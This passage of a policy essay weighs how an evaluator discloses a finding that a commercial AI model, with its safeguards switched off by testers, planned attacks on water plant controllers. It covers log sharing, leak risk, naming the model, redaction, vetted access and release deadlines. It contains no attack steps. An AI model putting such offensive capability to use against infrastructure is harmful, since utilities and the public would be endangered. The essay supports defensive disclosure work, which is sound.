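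The benefit of sharing the logs privately also needs to be weighed against the risk of a leak. Suppose the developer and each of the two reviewers have a 2% chance of leaking them during the year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6%, and the expected damage is between $12,000 and $118,000. If better classifiers and an independent check of the result would prevent between $150,000 and $500,000 of damage, sharing is worthwhile even with the highest expected damage and the lowest benefit.

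On the first day, the evaluator would tell the public that a commercial model succeeded in 70 of 100 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 78%. It would explain that testers had switched off the safeguards and supplied the facts about the plant, and that nobody was defending the plant. It would advise utilities to take controllers off the internet. For each withheld part, it would give the reason, the kinds of people with access, the date of the next decision and a commitment. It would round the cost per run, since an exact figure might identify the model before its name was due to be published.

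Two of the decisions would reverse if, before the report comes out, another laboratory showed publicly that an open-weight model can plan these attacks equally well. This is a realistic possibility, since open-weight models seem to be only months behind.

The evaluator should name the commercial model immediately. Attackers gain little from the name when they can download an equally good model without safeguards, so the added harm might fall to between $2,000 and $10,000. The name is also less useful to defenders, but if it still prevents $15,000 to $75,000 of damage, the benefit exceeds the harm across both ranges. This reasoning would not justify naming the open-weight model if only the evaluator knew what it could do.

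The evaluator should also drop its plan to send out the complete logs. Better classifiers on the commercial model would now do less good, because attackers could switch to the other model. If the benefit of sharing falls to between $20,000 and $80,000 and the risk of leaks stays the same, the net benefit would be between −$98,000 and $68,000. A short extract for the developer and a supervised reading session for the reviewers would be safer.

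The other four decisions stay the same, but the manufacturer should get a shorter deadline for fixing the controller, since attackers could use the open-weight model to look for the flaw. If attackers were already using the flaw, publishing a way to block it would probably prevent more damage than it caused, even if there were no patch.

Whether to publish the headline result depends most on whether utilities respond. Under the cautious assumptions, each utility that disconnects a controller prevents $2,000 of damage, so 25 utilities would have to disconnect one to offset the highest estimate of harm. Nobody has good evidence of how many would. The calculation also leaves out other benefits, such as letting legislators and other researchers check the evaluator's work. Those benefits may justify publication even if few utilities act.

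An evaluator could easily choose estimates that support what it already wanted to do, but if it writes them down, critics can at least challenge specific ones. It should make the estimates before it knows the score, and ask someone who runs a water plant to provide some of them. It may have to keep the estimates for an unpatched flaw private, since attackers could infer from a very high one that the flaw is worth looking for.

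### Objections to partial disclosure

The most basic objection to redacting a finding is that readers have to take it on trust. A company could exaggerate a result, withhold the evidence as too dangerous, and use the secrecy to make the result sound more impressive. A cryptographic commitment, such as a published hash of the withheld record, doesn't prevent this, because a false record can also have a valid hash.

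Independent checks help more, but they are uncommon. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and one person did the coding, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is still only 28%. Navaie suggests having outsiders verify a random selection of important claims. If they checked a fifth of claims and a company had made up five results, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of the five was checked. Until something like this exists, readers should give less weight to a result that nobody outside the organisation has checked, however good the reason for secrecy.

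Another objection is that vetted access favours insiders. Large companies and well-known universities can pass security checks and already know the people who grant access. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) describes the first recipients of Mythos Preview as a "handpicked group" of technology and security companies. The partners that Anthropic named at the launch of Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but no water or electricity utility. These partners received access to a model, not to evaluation records, but evaluators could easily choose reviewers in the same way. MLCommons' controlled reviews so far have included one by one of its own members.

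Access can widen later. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the newer model was available in one of the company's security products and would soon be in partners' tools. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. But the first group had a head start of more than four months. Evaluators could reduce this advantage by publishing the criteria for access, letting anyone apply, paying reviewers who lack a large employer's backing, and asking an independent body to choose who gets access. These steps would take time and money, and some favouritism would probably remain.

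Small utilities may be left out of advance notice for similar reasons. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so an early warning to 500 of them would miss 99%. The large utilities on the list would have time to protect themselves, but a leak would expose the small ones that hadn't been warned.

Most small utilities only need instructions, which can usually be public, so sending sensitive details to all 50,000 would be a mistake. Advance notice should therefore last only a few days and go mainly to organisations that can help many utilities at once, such as manufacturers, state agencies and WaterISAC. When the notice period ends, every utility should get the instructions at the same time, in a form that someone without security training can follow.

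A delay without an end date can become permanent, because the person who imposed it may leave and nobody gets into trouble for withholding the material. An end date helps only if it is enforced, so the evaluator could adopt a rule to release the material on that date unless a named person applies for an extension and gives a new reason. Under Navaie's scheme, outsiders could also challenge a restriction that had passed its review date.

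Automatic release would be reckless for some material. A log that shows how to damage a type of pump may stay dangerous for as long as plants use that pump, which could be decades. An evaluator with no plan to publish such material should say so, because calling the restriction a delay would mislead people who are waiting for the evidence. It should also explain its decision and arrange for someone independent to reconsider it every year or two.
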